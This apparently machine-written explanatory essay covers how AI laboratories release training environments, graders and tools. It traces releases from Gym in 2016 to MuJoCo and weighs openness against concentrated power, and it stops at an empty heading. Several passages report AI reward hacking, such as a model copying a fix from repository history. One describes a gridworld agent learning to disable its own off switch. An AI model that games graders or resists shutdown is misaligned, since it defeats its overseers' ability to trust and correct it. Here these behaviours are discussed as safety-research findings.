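# Openness and restriction in how AI laboratories release research tools and training environments

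## What a training environment is and what can be released

A large language model first learns to predict text. Much of its skill at longer tasks, such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet, comes later from reinforcement learning, in which developers let the model act, score the results and reinforce the behavior that scored well. A training environment consists of the software in which the model acts, the actions it can take there and their effects. The software might be a copy of a shopping website, a spreadsheet program, or a folder of source code with a bug in it.

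Some AI laboratories publish their training environments and the tools around them for anyone to use. Others build them in secret, or buy them from specialist firms on terms that shut out rivals. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe a growing market mostly out of public view. Supporters of publication fear that a handful of companies will otherwise control advanced AI, while those who favor restriction worry about what other people would train.

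### Observation, action, reward

CartPole is one of the simplest environments. It belongs to Gym, a public collection that OpenAI released in 2016 and that continues under the name Gymnasium. A pole stands on a cart that slides along a track, and the agent (the system that plays) has to keep the pole from falling over. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* sets out the rules. At each step the agent receives an observation of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It has two possible actions, pushing the cart left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode, meaning one run of the game, ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

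A program plays the game through two calls. The call `reset()` puts the pole nearly upright, with a little randomness, and returns the first observation. The call `step(action)` pushes the cart, moves the simulation forward and returns a new observation, a reward and two flags that show whether the run is over. In outline:

```
obs, info = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = agent.choose(obs)
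    obs, reward, fell, timeout, info = env.step(action)
    done = fell or timeout
```

This code does not train the agent. If the agent pushes at random, the pole soon falls, as Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* notes. Learning requires a separate program, the training algorithm, which collects the rewards and adjusts the agent's internal numbers so that choices that lead to long runs become more likely. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) deliberately standardised the environment and left the agent to the user. A laboratory can therefore publish an environment without publishing anything about the systems it trains there.

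### The same loop in a coding task

A coding task uses the same loop in a much larger environment. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern by collecting reported problems that somebody had later fixed from GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. It kept the cases in which at least one test, a small program that checks how the code behaves, failed before the fix and passed after it. The model gets the report, which averages 195 words, and the whole code base as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. The human fix typically changes about 33 of those lines.

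*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) published 32,079 tasks of this kind. One dates from June 2021 and comes from a repository (a project's folder of code with its full history) belonging to the software company Elastic. The dataset's page, *SWE rebench V2*, lists the fields of each record: the exact version of the code, the human fix, the tests that must go from failing to passing, the tests that must keep passing, and the name of a container image. A container is a sealed package holding the code and every program it depends on, so each attempt starts from an identical state.

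Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* documents how public training code runs such a task. Reset starts a fresh container and returns the written instruction. The model then issues a command, such as one to open a file or run a script, and the container executes it. The output is the next observation. This repeats for many turns until the model submits its work, and then the grader runs once and produces a numerical reward. The coding task therefore usually gives a reward only at the end, whereas CartPole gives one at every step. Harbor is a format for tasks like these, and Harbor's *Overview* describes a task as a folder with an instruction, a recipe for the container and a test script that writes the reward to a file.

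A task is one goal set inside an environment, with its starting state. The grader is the program or model that scores an attempt at the task and so supplies the reward. These terms are not used consistently. Barber and Denain count the grader as part of the task, while *AutoGym* (2026), which describes a system for generating environments, uses the term "verifier" instead of "grader". The number of tasks per environment also varies. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one.

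The two main kinds of grader are programs that run tests and models that read the attempt and score it. *SWE-RM* (2025) extends the second approach to training software agents, on the ground that test suites are noisy and give sparse feedback. Either kind of grader has to agree with the task. *UI-Mate* (2026) sets the minimum condition that the grader R must give nothing to the untouched starting state, R(E₀) = 0, and full marks to a finished one, R(E*) = 1. Badertdinov and colleagues applied a version of this check to their coding tasks. They ran each project's full test suite before and after the human fix, repeated the run three times and threw out any task whose results varied between repeats. Roughly one in 900 of the 29.5 million proposed code changes they began with survived all their filters.

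### Why a task can teach nothing

A sound task may still be useless for training, and the reason is arithmetic. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives the formula. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

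Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two pass and earn 1 each while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every rᵢ equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing to the update and the computer time spent on it is wasted. *DAPO* discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones, which raised the trained model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

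Partial credit helps less than one might hope. For *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Sagtani and Garg built an environment in which a model diagnoses failed AI training runs and can earn fractions of a point. They first trained a small model on worked answers. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it had still not mastered, its three test attempts all got the same score because it made the same mistake each time. Sixty further steps of reinforcement learning added 0.22 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from zero. Sagtani and Garg think the identical scores probably explain this result, but they have not proven it, and a bigger model or a longer run might behave differently.

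The rule is also specific to methods that compare attempts. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a family of methods in which the model learns from its own successful attempts. These methods can still use a group in which every attempt passes, but when every attempt fails, the standard version gives the model nothing to imitate.

For most present training, though, a task's usefulness depends on its pass rate, which varies with the model being trained. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. Once a task reaches a pass rate of about 70 per cent, a developer might drop it for something harder. A published set of tasks therefore goes out of date as models improve. Tasks that have become too easy for a leading laboratory's model may be about right for a university group with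 a smaller one, and the hardest tasks may be useless to that group until its model improves.

### The grader decides what is learned

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, without finishing the course. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. OpenAI's researchers wanted the agent to race, but their grader only counted points.

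Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. In a coding environment, a model might search the repository's history for a later version of the code and copy the fix. The tests would then pass, and training would make the model more likely to copy fixes in the future.

The mathematics leaves no room for good intentions on the developer's part. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Write p_G for the probability that the model gives a correct answer and p_H for the probability that it gives a wrong answer the grader accepts. Training pushes up the sum

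p = p_G + p_H

and only the sum. The score can climb while p_G falls, if p_H rises faster. Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee to tell the two apart from the training record alone, however complete it is, because a record full of hacks can look exactly like one full of honest successes. Somebody has to check answers by other means. Whoever writes the grader therefore settles a good part of what the model becomes, and anyone who receives the grader can inspect that choice, flaws included.

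### What a laboratory can hand over

The interface is the least revealing part of a training environment. It is the set of calls, such as `reset` and `step`, through which training code and environments exchange data, and it contains nothing for a model to learn from. A recipient can use it to build environments that other people's code will run, or to connect one training program to many environments. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, a current example, packages environments in containers behind Gym-style calls. A committee of companies including Meta's PyTorch group, Nvidia and Microsoft steers it.

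With an environment, the recipient can run a model, watch what it does and write new tasks. When OpenAI announced Gym, it complained that published results were hard to compare because small differences in the reward or the permitted actions could drastically change a task's difficulty, which is why exact copies matter. Tasks save the recipient the work of inventing goals and starting states, but without graders the recipient has to judge the attempts by hand or write new checks. A recipient who has the environment, tasks and graders can test a model, train one or look for ways to cheat.

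Many task packages also contain reference solutions, which may be more useful for training than they look. In Sagtani and Garg's study, training on 1,200 worked answers raised the small model's score on the hard tasks from 0.309 to 0.828. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point, with the grader but without the answers, raised it to 0.325. The gap will often be narrower, because this result comes from one small model and a short run, with perfect answers to copy. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, released recorded attempts alongside their 2,438 coding tasks, so others can train on the records without running the environment.

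Training code turns scores into changes in the model. *DAPO* came with its code and about 17,000 mathematics problems, each with a whole-number answer that a simple rule can check. The DAPO team had scored 30 with the standard method, where the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported 47, and suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. Anyone with enough computing power and a model to start from can use the DAPO release to repeat the run and alter it. The team started from a Qwen model whose weights Alibaba had published.

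Weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model. A recipient can use them to run the model, study it and train it further, but they don't include the means to repeat the original training. Reflection, an American laboratory, published an open-weight model called Beam in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks on 10,500 advanced chips. Someone who downloads Beam gets the skill those attempts produced, but not the environments in which they took place.

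In hosted access, the owner runs the environment or model as a service without giving out a copy, and the recipient sends in work and gets back scores or answers. In structured access, a form of hosted access, the owner also chooses who may use the service, controls how they use it, and can watch for abuse and cut people off. Recipients can use the service for measurement and sometimes for training, but they can inspect the grader only if the owner allows it.

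### Degrees of release

A laboratory may make each of these parts available to a different degree. Buyers can pay for exclusivity, which two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain estimated raises the price to roughly four to five times the ordinary one.

| Degree | Who can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | The laboratory alone | An environment that an in-house team builds for its own models |
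| Sold exclusively | One buyer | A copy of an office program that a specialist firm builds for a single laboratory |
| Sold to several buyers | Any laboratory that pays | The same copy, offered to competitors as well |
| Hosted access | Users of a service that the owner runs | A grader that returns scores while its code stays with the owner |
| Partly public | Anyone, for the published parts | Tasks without their graders, or weights without the training code |
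| Public under a free licence | Anyone, with the right to change it and pass it on | The environment and grader of Sagtani and Garg, under the MIT licence |

The rows can overlap. Sagtani and Garg's environment is free to download and also runs on a hosted service for people who would rather not set it up themselves. The last row is the most open, where openness means publishing code, tasks, methods or data so that anyone may use and change them. A laboratory that publishes only its weights is open only in that respect.

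### Power and safety

The usual argument for release is that it could help prevent concentration of power, in which one or a few groups control advanced AI and the commercial, scientific, military or political advantages it could bring. Training environments shape what models can do. If only one company had good environments for scientific research, for example, it could end up with the only models that are good at research, even if its rivals had as many chips.

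Laboratories that restrict release "on safety grounds" may have different risks in mind. One is misuse, where a person deliberately uses a tool to cause harm. Many environments are dual use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful ends. For example, a model trained to find security holes so that engineers can close them has also learned a skill that attackers could use. Another risk is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This could happen without malicious intent, for instance if a well-meaning group trained a capable agent with a carelessly designed grader.

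The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers both of these dangers in separate safety sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The remaining danger, that developers become less careful as they race each other, is harder to test for in a single model. Developers who expect a rival to overtake them have a reason to cut their testing short, and a release that helps rivals catch up may strengthen that reason. Because this danger comes from how companies respond to each other, a release could add to it even if nobody misused the tool.

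For all of these, the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what is already possible. An environment for practising cyberattacks adds little if a close equivalent is already free to download, but it could add a good deal if it is hard to build and the only one of its kind.

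## What laboratories released from 2016 to 2022 and why

Between April and December 2016, OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook and Google's DeepMind all published software for training agents in simulated worlds, most of them video games. Academics had set the example with the Arcade Learning Environment, a public set of Atari 2600 games that let researchers compare scores across papers. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, called it "an incredible boon" to research. Agents then usually started from random behaviour and learned one game at a time, so researchers used these environments mainly to compare learning algorithms.

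| Date | Laboratory | Release | Where the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | OpenAI | Gym | Small control problems, Atari games, simulated robots |
| July 2016 | Microsoft | Project Malmo | Minecraft |
| November 2016 | Facebook | TorchCraft | StarCraft: Brood War |
| December 2016 | DeepMind | DeepMind Lab | 3D mazes and arenas |
| December 2016 | OpenAI | Universe | Flash games, web pages and other programs |
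| August 2017 | DeepMind and Blizzard | StarCraft II Learning Environment | StarCraft II |
| November 2017 | DeepMind | AI Safety Gridworlds | Small grids |
| November 2019 | OpenAI | Safety Gym | Simulated robots among hazards |
| October 2021 to May 2022 | DeepMind | MuJoCo | Any scene a user builds in the physics engine |

### Gym

OpenAI released Gym as a public beta in late April 2016, and Fortune (2016) introduced it as a free training "gym" for programmers. It consisted of a library of environments and a website. OpenAI sorted the environments into five collections. The easiest held small problems from the research literature, such as CartPole. Another held exercises like adding long numbers, which were hard only because the agent had to work out the procedure from examples alone. The other three covered Atari games, the board game Go against a fixed computer opponent, and simulated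 robots. All the environments used the same `reset` and `step` calls, so a researcher could move a learning algorithm from one to another with little rewriting.

Users posted their scores on Gym's website with a write-up and a link to their code. Brockman and colleagues did not want a contest. Researchers can test an image classifier on pictures it has never seen, but Gym's agents trained and performed in the same environment, so a high score might only show that somebody had tuned the algorithm to that task. Other people could check for such tuning if they had the code. Brockman and colleagues also wanted to know how many episodes an agent needed to learn, because differences in final scores could simply reflect differences in computing power.

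Each environment in OpenAI Gym had a version number. If OpenAI changed how CartPole-v0 worked, it would publish the new version as CartPole-v1 so that researchers would not confuse old results with new ones.

### DeepMind Lab and Universe

DeepMind open-sourced DeepMind Lab on 3 December 2016, and OpenAI released Universe two days later. Both wanted to move agents from simple arcade games to richer worlds, but they took opposite approaches.

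*DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) adapts the engine of Quake III Arena, a shooting game from 1999. The agent is a floating orb that sees through its own camera. In the simplest levels, it earns a small reward for collecting an apple and a large one for a melon, and loses a little for touching a lemon. Other levels have fixed mazes, mazes generated anew for each episode, or laser tag against computer opponents. After each picture, the game waits for the agent's next action, then advances by a number of frames the researcher has chosen. This means a slow agent is not at a disadvantage and a fast one can train faster than real time. On a desktop computer with a graphics card, the software produced nearly 1,000 small images a second in a maze level. Researchers can lay out new levels in a text file and write scripts to change the rewards.

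OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes a platform that ran existing games without modifying them. Each program ran in a container behind a remote desktop, the kind of software a technician uses to operate someone else's computer. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI needed no access to a program's source code, so in principle it could turn any program into an environment. The first release had 1,000 Flash games (small games that ran in web browsers), the Atari games, and 80 browser exercises that ranged from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a mock email program.

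Only 100 of the Flash games had reward functions. A program can read an Atari score out of the game's memory, but Flash games stored their scores in too many different ways for that to work. OpenAI instead built a neural network that read the score off the screen, despite odd fonts and moving backgrounds, and passed it to the agent as a reward. People could play the other 900 games to record demonstrations, but an agent could not learn them by reinforcement until somebody supplied a score.

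The games also kept running whether or not the agent was ready. When OpenAI's agents played over the public internet, their responses took effect on average about 150 milliseconds after an event on the screen. Agents could still learn in an easy case. A starter agent took an hour to reach a score of +17 out of 21 at Pong, in a version so fast that people scored only −11.

### Minecraft and StarCraft

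Microsoft had bought Minecraft, a game of building with blocks, in 2014. *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research* (Linn, 2016) describes Project Malmo, a modification of the game that lets an agent sense and act inside it. A small group of outside scientists tried it privately before the public release. Agents could learn to build things, find their way through mazes or stay out of lava, and experiments could run faster than the game's normal pace. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia who took part in the private trial, welcomed a common testing ground because researchers often built their own test worlds and then could not compare their results with anyone else's. By December, Katja Hofmann, who led the project, guessed that perhaps 100 laboratories were using it, according to Scientific American's *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs*.

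In *TorchCraft*, Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues (2016) at Facebook connected StarCraft: Brood War to the machine-learning library Torch. Facebook did not own the game, in which players gather resources and build armies. The software inserts code into the running game that sends out the state of play as a structured list, including the position, health and weapons of units, then waits for the agent's commands and passes them to the game. Most Atari agents had worked from pixels. Using a list of units instead made it easier to try many different kinds of model.

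DeepMind developed its own StarCraft platform with help from Blizzard, the game's maker. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, announced the plan at Blizzard's convention in November 2016, and the release followed nine months later. Blizzard supplied an interface that let programs control the game, a Linux version, and 65,000 anonymised recordings of human matches, and promised more than half a million within weeks. DeepMind added a free toolset for connecting agents and seven mini-games, including one that rewards an agent for moving a soldier to a beacon.

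The full game came with two types of reward. One depends only on the result, at the end of a match that can last an hour. The other follows the game's running score for resources, units and buildings, which gives an agent something to learn from during the match but is only loosely related to winning. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017) reported in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* that their initial agents did well on the mini-games but, with either reward, could not win a single full match against the easiest built-in opponent.

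### Environments for safety research

DeepMind and OpenAI also released environments designed to expose unsafe behaviour. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built worlds of at most ten by ten squares to illustrate eight problems, such as whether an agent lets people switch it off and whether it behaves the same when its supervisor is away. Each world has a reward function R, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function R*, which measures what the researchers want. The two functions differ in four of the eight problems.

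One of these worlds has a box in the agent's way. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step costs 1. The quickest route takes five steps and pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives this route a reward R of 45 but a hidden score R* of 35, because the hidden function subtracts 10 for the irreversible push. A route two steps longer pushes the box sideways and scores 43 on both, so an agent that maximises R will push the box into the corner.

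The off-switch world has a starker result. The agent must cross a square that, half the time, freezes it until the episode ends at 100 steps. The direct route takes eight steps, so the agent gets 42 if it is lucky and −100 if it isn't:

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

If the agent first steps on a button that disables its off switch, the trip takes twelve steps and always earns 38. Ordinary training therefore teaches the agent to press the button. The hidden function counts only the episodes without an interruption, where the direct route earns 42, compared with 38 for the route that includes the button.

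Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning algorithms. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward, but they did badly on the hidden function in problems where it differed from the reward. The researchers had expected this because the algorithms had no built-in way to deal with the problem. They published the suite because no comprehensive set of environments for safety problems existed, and shared datasets had sped up other branches of machine learning. The grids are still in use. The 2026 work on danger signals tests agents on five of them, using written descriptions of the layout, and adds office versions of the same dilemmas, such as a database migration.

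OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) focused on agents that must respect safety limits while they are still learning, when they have to try unfamiliar actions, some of which may be dangerous. Its robots, which *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists as Point, Car and Doggo, steer towards a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. The software records safety violations separately from the reward, so a researcher can see whether a better score came with more collisions. Safety Gym was free, but it relied on MuJoCo, a commercial physics engine, so in 2019 a team needed a MuJoCo licence to run it.

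### MuJoCo

MuJoCo calculates how objects move and press against one another, such as a robot's foot against the floor. Gym's simulated robots ran on it. An institutional licence cost at least $3,000 a year, according to a Cardiff University paper quoted in TechTalks' *What MuJoCo’s acquisition means for DeepMind’s AI & robotics research* (2021). Many Gym users complained about having to pay, and in 2017 OpenAI published Roboschool, which included free substitutes for eight of the MuJoCo environments.

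DeepMind then bought MuJoCo and removed the fee. It released the engine as a free compiled program in October 2021 and published the source code in May 2022. In between, researchers could run the engine without paying but could not read or change its code. In *Open-sourcing MuJoCo*, Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool (2022) argued that robotics needed a simulator of this kind because users cannot modify commercial simulators, and academic ones suffer when their maintainers graduate. A free simulator backed by a company might avoid both problems.

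Removing the licence fee saved money, but TechTalks pointed out that such fees were a very small part of the cost of training robots in simulation. OpenAI, for example, had trained Dactyl, a robotic hand, on a cluster of around 30,000 processor cores. A university group could now get the simulator for free and still be unable to pay for that much computing.

### The reasons in the announcements

OpenAI's stated reasons for Gym were that published results were difficult to compare and that the existing public environments were too similar to one another and often hard to set up. OpenAI was thinking of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled pictures that had driven progress in computer vision. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, similarly told Quartz that better and more varied environments were among the best ways to speed up AI research, a statement repeated in Shacknews' *Google's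 Deepmind And Blizzard Release StarCraft 2 API*.

Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) emphasized outside help in *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab*. They wrote that DeepMind had used the platform internally for some time but had barely begun to explore what it could do. They invited users to add levels and hoped that others would shape its development. OpenAI asked more of outsiders with Universe. It wanted permission from game owners, people to train agents and record themselves playing, and programmers to connect new games, because it had more games waiting than its staff could handle.

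Vinyals and colleagues had a further reason for releasing their StarCraft environment. They thought the field needed problems that its existing methods could not solve, and StarCraft was one. They also liked that it was a commercial game made by other people, because researchers who test an algorithm on it cannot have designed the challenge to suit the algorithm.

The announcements of Gym, Universe and DeepMind Lab contain nothing about keeping a few companies from controlling AI. OpenAI's founders made that argument about the organisation as a whole, some years before it became more closed. The practical reasons are believable because the laboratories had the same problems. OpenAI had built Gym to speed up its own research, and DeepMind had built its Lab to train its own agents. They had already paid for much of this work when they decided to publish.

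### What the laboratories gained

Recruitment is the easiest private benefit to document, because the posts contain job advertisements. OpenAI told readers that "one particularly great way" to contribute to Universe was to join the company. Its Gym announcement mentioned that the Berkeley researchers behind some of the robot tasks would join OpenAI that summer. *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2021) ends its invitation to work on MuJoCo with "we're hiring". TechTalks expected that giving the engine to small teams would help DeepMind train people it might later hire.

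Prestige is harder to trace as a motive. OpenAI hoped that Universe would do for agents what ImageNet had done for computer vision, and whoever builds the standard test in a field can expect citations from a large share of its papers. When outsiders work on a laboratory's platform, the laboratory can easily run their algorithms on its own environments, compare their results directly with its own, and use the levels they build. Malmo also benefited Microsoft by bringing students and researchers to a game it owned. The companies did not list these gains as motives, so how much they influenced the releases is guesswork.

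Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, gave a more openly competitive explanation in *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI. Considering how much time the company had spent on Universe, he concluded that "AI's new strategic battleground is about environments and computation, rather than static datasets". He reasoned that data had been the crucial resource while researchers mostly trained systems to classify things, but now that they were training agents to act, an organisation needed to be able to obtain or create many rich environments. Clark thought this realisation also motivated TorchCraft, the StarCraft II project, DeepMind Lab and Malmo.

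Every project Clark named was one that a company had released or was planning to release, although his argument sounds like a case for keeping environments private. One reason may be that publishing increased the supply of environments. Universe depended on other people's games, and companies such as EA and Valve gave permission for agents to play theirs. A published environment also gave rivals little they could sell, since the skills agents learned in one game hardly carried over to another. Hernández-Orallo told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that a system trained in one maze was "completely lost" if somebody changed the maze's colour. Clark's battleground also included computation, which Gym's users mostly had to find for themselves, although Amazon offered some of them vouchers worth $250.

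### What became of the tools

OpenAI gave up on Universe within about sixteen months. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), the company had not been able to get good results from it. The environments did not wait for the agent, could run only in real time, and often failed because they had to detect the state of the game from the screen. These faults came with the remote desktop, which had also made it possible to include almost any program. The replacement, Gym Retro, ran old console games in emulators, as the Arcade Learning Environment had done. It had over 1,000 games by the time of OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018). OpenAI added a notice to Universe's code directing users to the new library, and it retired Roboschool in the same way in September 2019. OpenAI had imagined Universe leading to agents that would browse the web and edit spreadsheets. That ambition has outlasted the software,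 and current training environments include copies of shopping websites and spreadsheet programs.

Gym had far more users, but OpenAI did little to maintain it. The Farama Foundation (2022), a nonprofit that maintains reinforcement learning tools, says that maintenance dwindled after the release and had stopped by late 2020. In early 2021 OpenAI handed control to the volunteers who later formed the foundation. They found that Gym often would not install. In October 2022 they moved development to Gymnasium, their continuation of the code, which most programmers could adopt by changing one line.

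The volunteers also fixed a flaw in the interface. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that Gym had not clearly separated two ways an episode can end. In CartPole, for example, the pole may fall, or time may run out with the pole still upright. Many algorithms estimate how much reward the agent can still expect from its current state. That amount is zero after a fall, but not when time runs out, because the agent could have carried on. An algorithm that treats both endings alike learns to expect no further reward from a well-balanced pole at the last step. Gymnasium reports the two endings separately.

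Publication did not guarantee comparable results. OpenAI and DeepMind had worked with different versions of the Atari software, which worried the Arcade Learning Environment's original developers. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* describes how the parties agreed to merge their changes into one public version, which the foundation finished only with that release.

Even so, Gym became what Towers and colleagues call the "de facto standard" for the field. According to the Farama Foundation, by October 2022 it had more than 43 million installations, over 32,000 GitHub projects that used it, and more than 4,500 citations on Google Scholar. Installations overstate the number of users, since automated systems install the same package repeatedly, but the other two figures also suggest wide use. Fewer figures are available for Gymnasium alone. SourcePulse's *Gymnasium by Farama-Foundation* listed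 11,946 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks, in May 2026. The foundation now counts more than 400 million installations across all its libraries. It had no paid staff when it took over Gym's development, and in its 2022 announcement it asked for donations so that the main developers could work full time.

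## The case for openness as a guard against concentrated power

The announcements of Gym, Universe and DeepMind Lab gave practical reasons for publishing, but OpenAI's founders also had a political argument. They wrote in their founding statement of December 2015, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Elon Musk, one of the founders, told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because if everyone had AI powers, no individual or small group could have an AI superpower. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders discussed whether a few systems controlled by big corporations or many independent ones would be safer. They decided that many competing systems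 would check one another, and this was why Musk thought OpenAI should publish code that other people could build on.

Musk argues that publication could prevent a monopoly, because rivals with the same tools can keep up. He says it could also protect against a laboratory that misbehaves, because other people will have systems strong enough to resist it. Supporters of openness often add that outsiders can hold a laboratory to account only if they can inspect what it builds.

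A release can support one of these claims without supporting the others. For example, a dominant company that publishes its graders lets outsiders inspect its work but remains dominant. Competition among five companies also doesn't let outsiders check their work if none of them publishes anything.

### How secrecy favours large groups

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) mostly uses "openness" to mean the prompt release of all relevant source code and platforms, and the free publication of algorithms and insights. If every developer has these, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can then build systems close to the best, so a single developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits. Bostrom quotes Musk's statement as an example of this reasoning. His main reservation about openness is that a closer race makes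 it harder for the leader to pause for safety work.

A short footnote in Bostrom's paper has a model of why secrecy favours size. He calls it too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher comes across any given idea at random, at an average rate of r per year. The chance of still not having the idea after y years is e^(−ry), so a lone researcher finds it with probability

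p = 1 − e^(−ry)

A group of n researchers who tell each other everything, and tell outsiders nothing, searches n times as fast:

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

Success takes all k ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability p^k and the group with probability q^k. The group's advantage is (q/p)^k.

Bostrom gives no numbers, but we can set r = 0.1, which means a researcher would need ten years on average to find a given idea, and compare one person with a closed group of ten over one year.

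| Ideas still to find | Lone researcher's chance | Closed group's chance | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 290 |
| 5 | 0.0008% | 10% | 12,900 |

The group has ten times as many people as the lone researcher, but with five ideas to find it is about 12,900 times as likely to succeed. Suppose somebody publishes four of the five. Both sides then need only the last one, and the group is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed. Publication improves both sides' chances, raising the group's from 10 to 63 per cent and the lone researcher's from about 1 in 128,000 to almost 1 in 10.

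If only one idea is missing, the chance that at least one of ten people working separately finds it is 63 per cent, the same as for a group of ten who share their work. If five ideas are missing and nobody shares, the chance that at least one of the ten finds them all is about 1 in 13,000, while the group's chance is 1 in 10. In this model, most of what a big closed laboratory gains from its size comes from internal sharing, and publication extends that sharing to everyone.

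The calculation assumes that large groups also publish. Suppose three of the five ideas are public, and a large group has found a fourth and kept it secret. The group needs one more idea and the lone researcher needs two, so the group's advantage is about 70. A laboratory that reads everything and publishes nothing keeps a lead over those who share, however much they publish.

Training environments fit the multiplicative model only loosely. A missing idea stops the whole project, but a laboratory with no chemistry environment still gets a working AI system that is worse at chemistry. Companies can also buy environments more easily than insights. The multiplicative model fits long tasks that need several skills better, because a system that cannot read a spreadsheet will not finish a financial report however well it writes.

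### Who gains when everyone has the same tools

Once algorithms are public, computing power matters more, and it costs money. Bostrom therefore expected influence over advanced AI to follow existing wealth and political power more closely. He also saw a possible benefit. He thought one company was more likely to make a decisive discovery in secret than to acquire most of the world's computing power, so a contest over hardware might leave more countries and companies with a share. A university group or a poor country would gain little from this. The more that computing power limits such outsiders today, the less a free training environment will help them.

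Bostrom also considered a case where computing power is plentiful and only one algorithmic insight is missing. Under secrecy, a large organisation would probably find it first, since few others would have all the earlier ideas. Under openness, everybody has those ideas, and a group's chance of finding the last one is roughly proportional to its size. Some small group, which Bostrom pictures as "a guy in a garage", could then win outright. Openness would in that case have made it more likely that a few people gain control of the future, the outcome Musk wanted to prevent. Because nobody knew whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck, Bostrom called the overall effect of openness on existing powers ambiguous.

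Bostrom was also unsure whether dispersed power was desirable. Some future technology might make attack much easier than defence. If an engineered microbe were easy to make and hard to stop, for example, every additional group able to make one would add to the chance that somebody released it. Bostrom therefore saw value in what he calls a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making body at the top, and he expected openness to make one less likely. A singleton need not be a dictatorship, since many people could have a say in it. On balance, he judged the political effects of closer competition to be negative if the priority is to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

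Someone who cares most about people alive today has good reason to prefer a world in which many groups have some of the benefits of advanced AI, even if that world is a little more dangerous. A civilisation with advanced AI could have enormous resources, and Bostrom notes that a person may gain far more by going from no share of them to a small one than from a small share to a large one.

Any guarantee against monopoly also has to last until advanced AI arrives. Bostrom pointed out that a laboratory could avoid some of the risks by publishing early and closing later, but its early openness would then not be a credible commitment to share the eventual benefits. OpenAI later did much the same. A 2024 essay for the policy institute Chatham House, which argues for open-source AI, quotes the key admission from the company's February 2023 manifesto: "we were wrong in our original thinking about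 openness".

OpenAI could less easily take back the tools it had already released. When it stopped maintaining Gym, volunteers could continue developing the code because they had a copy and the right to change it. Publishing a tool therefore gives the public lasting access to it, but tools become outdated, and the public has no right to their replacements.

### Openness as insurance

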